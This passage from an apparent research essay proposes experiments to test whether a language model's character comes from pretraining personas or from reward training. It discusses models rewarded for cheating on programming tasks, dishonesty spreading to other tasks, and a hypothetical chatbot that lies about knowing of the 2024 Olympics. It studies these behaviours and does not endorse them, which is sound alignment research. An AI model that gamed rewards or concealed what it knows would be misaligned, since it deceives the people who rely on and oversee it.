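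A better test would start with models like those of Tice and colleagues, which differ only in the text about AI they were trained on, and give them all the same reward training in increasing amounts. If the differences in character faded while the models' skills kept improving, reward training would be displacing what they had learned in pretraining. If the differences lasted, the evidence for the persona account would be much stronger. Tice and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and Minder and colleagues list whether their persona survives reinforcement learning as an open problem.

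Researchers could also reward a model for cheating on programming tasks, with and without telling it that cheating is allowed. The persona account predicts that permission would keep dishonesty from spreading to other tasks, as it did with insecure code. If dishonesty spread equally in both cases even after long training, it would be more likely that the model had learned a general strategy for getting reward.

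Behaviour alone may not show which character a model has acquired. Marks and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could enact a character who knows about them and lies, or switch to one who honestly doesn't know because its knowledge ends in 2020. The replies would be identical. Researchers would need to find out which persona is active inside the model, and whether changing that persona still changes what the system does.
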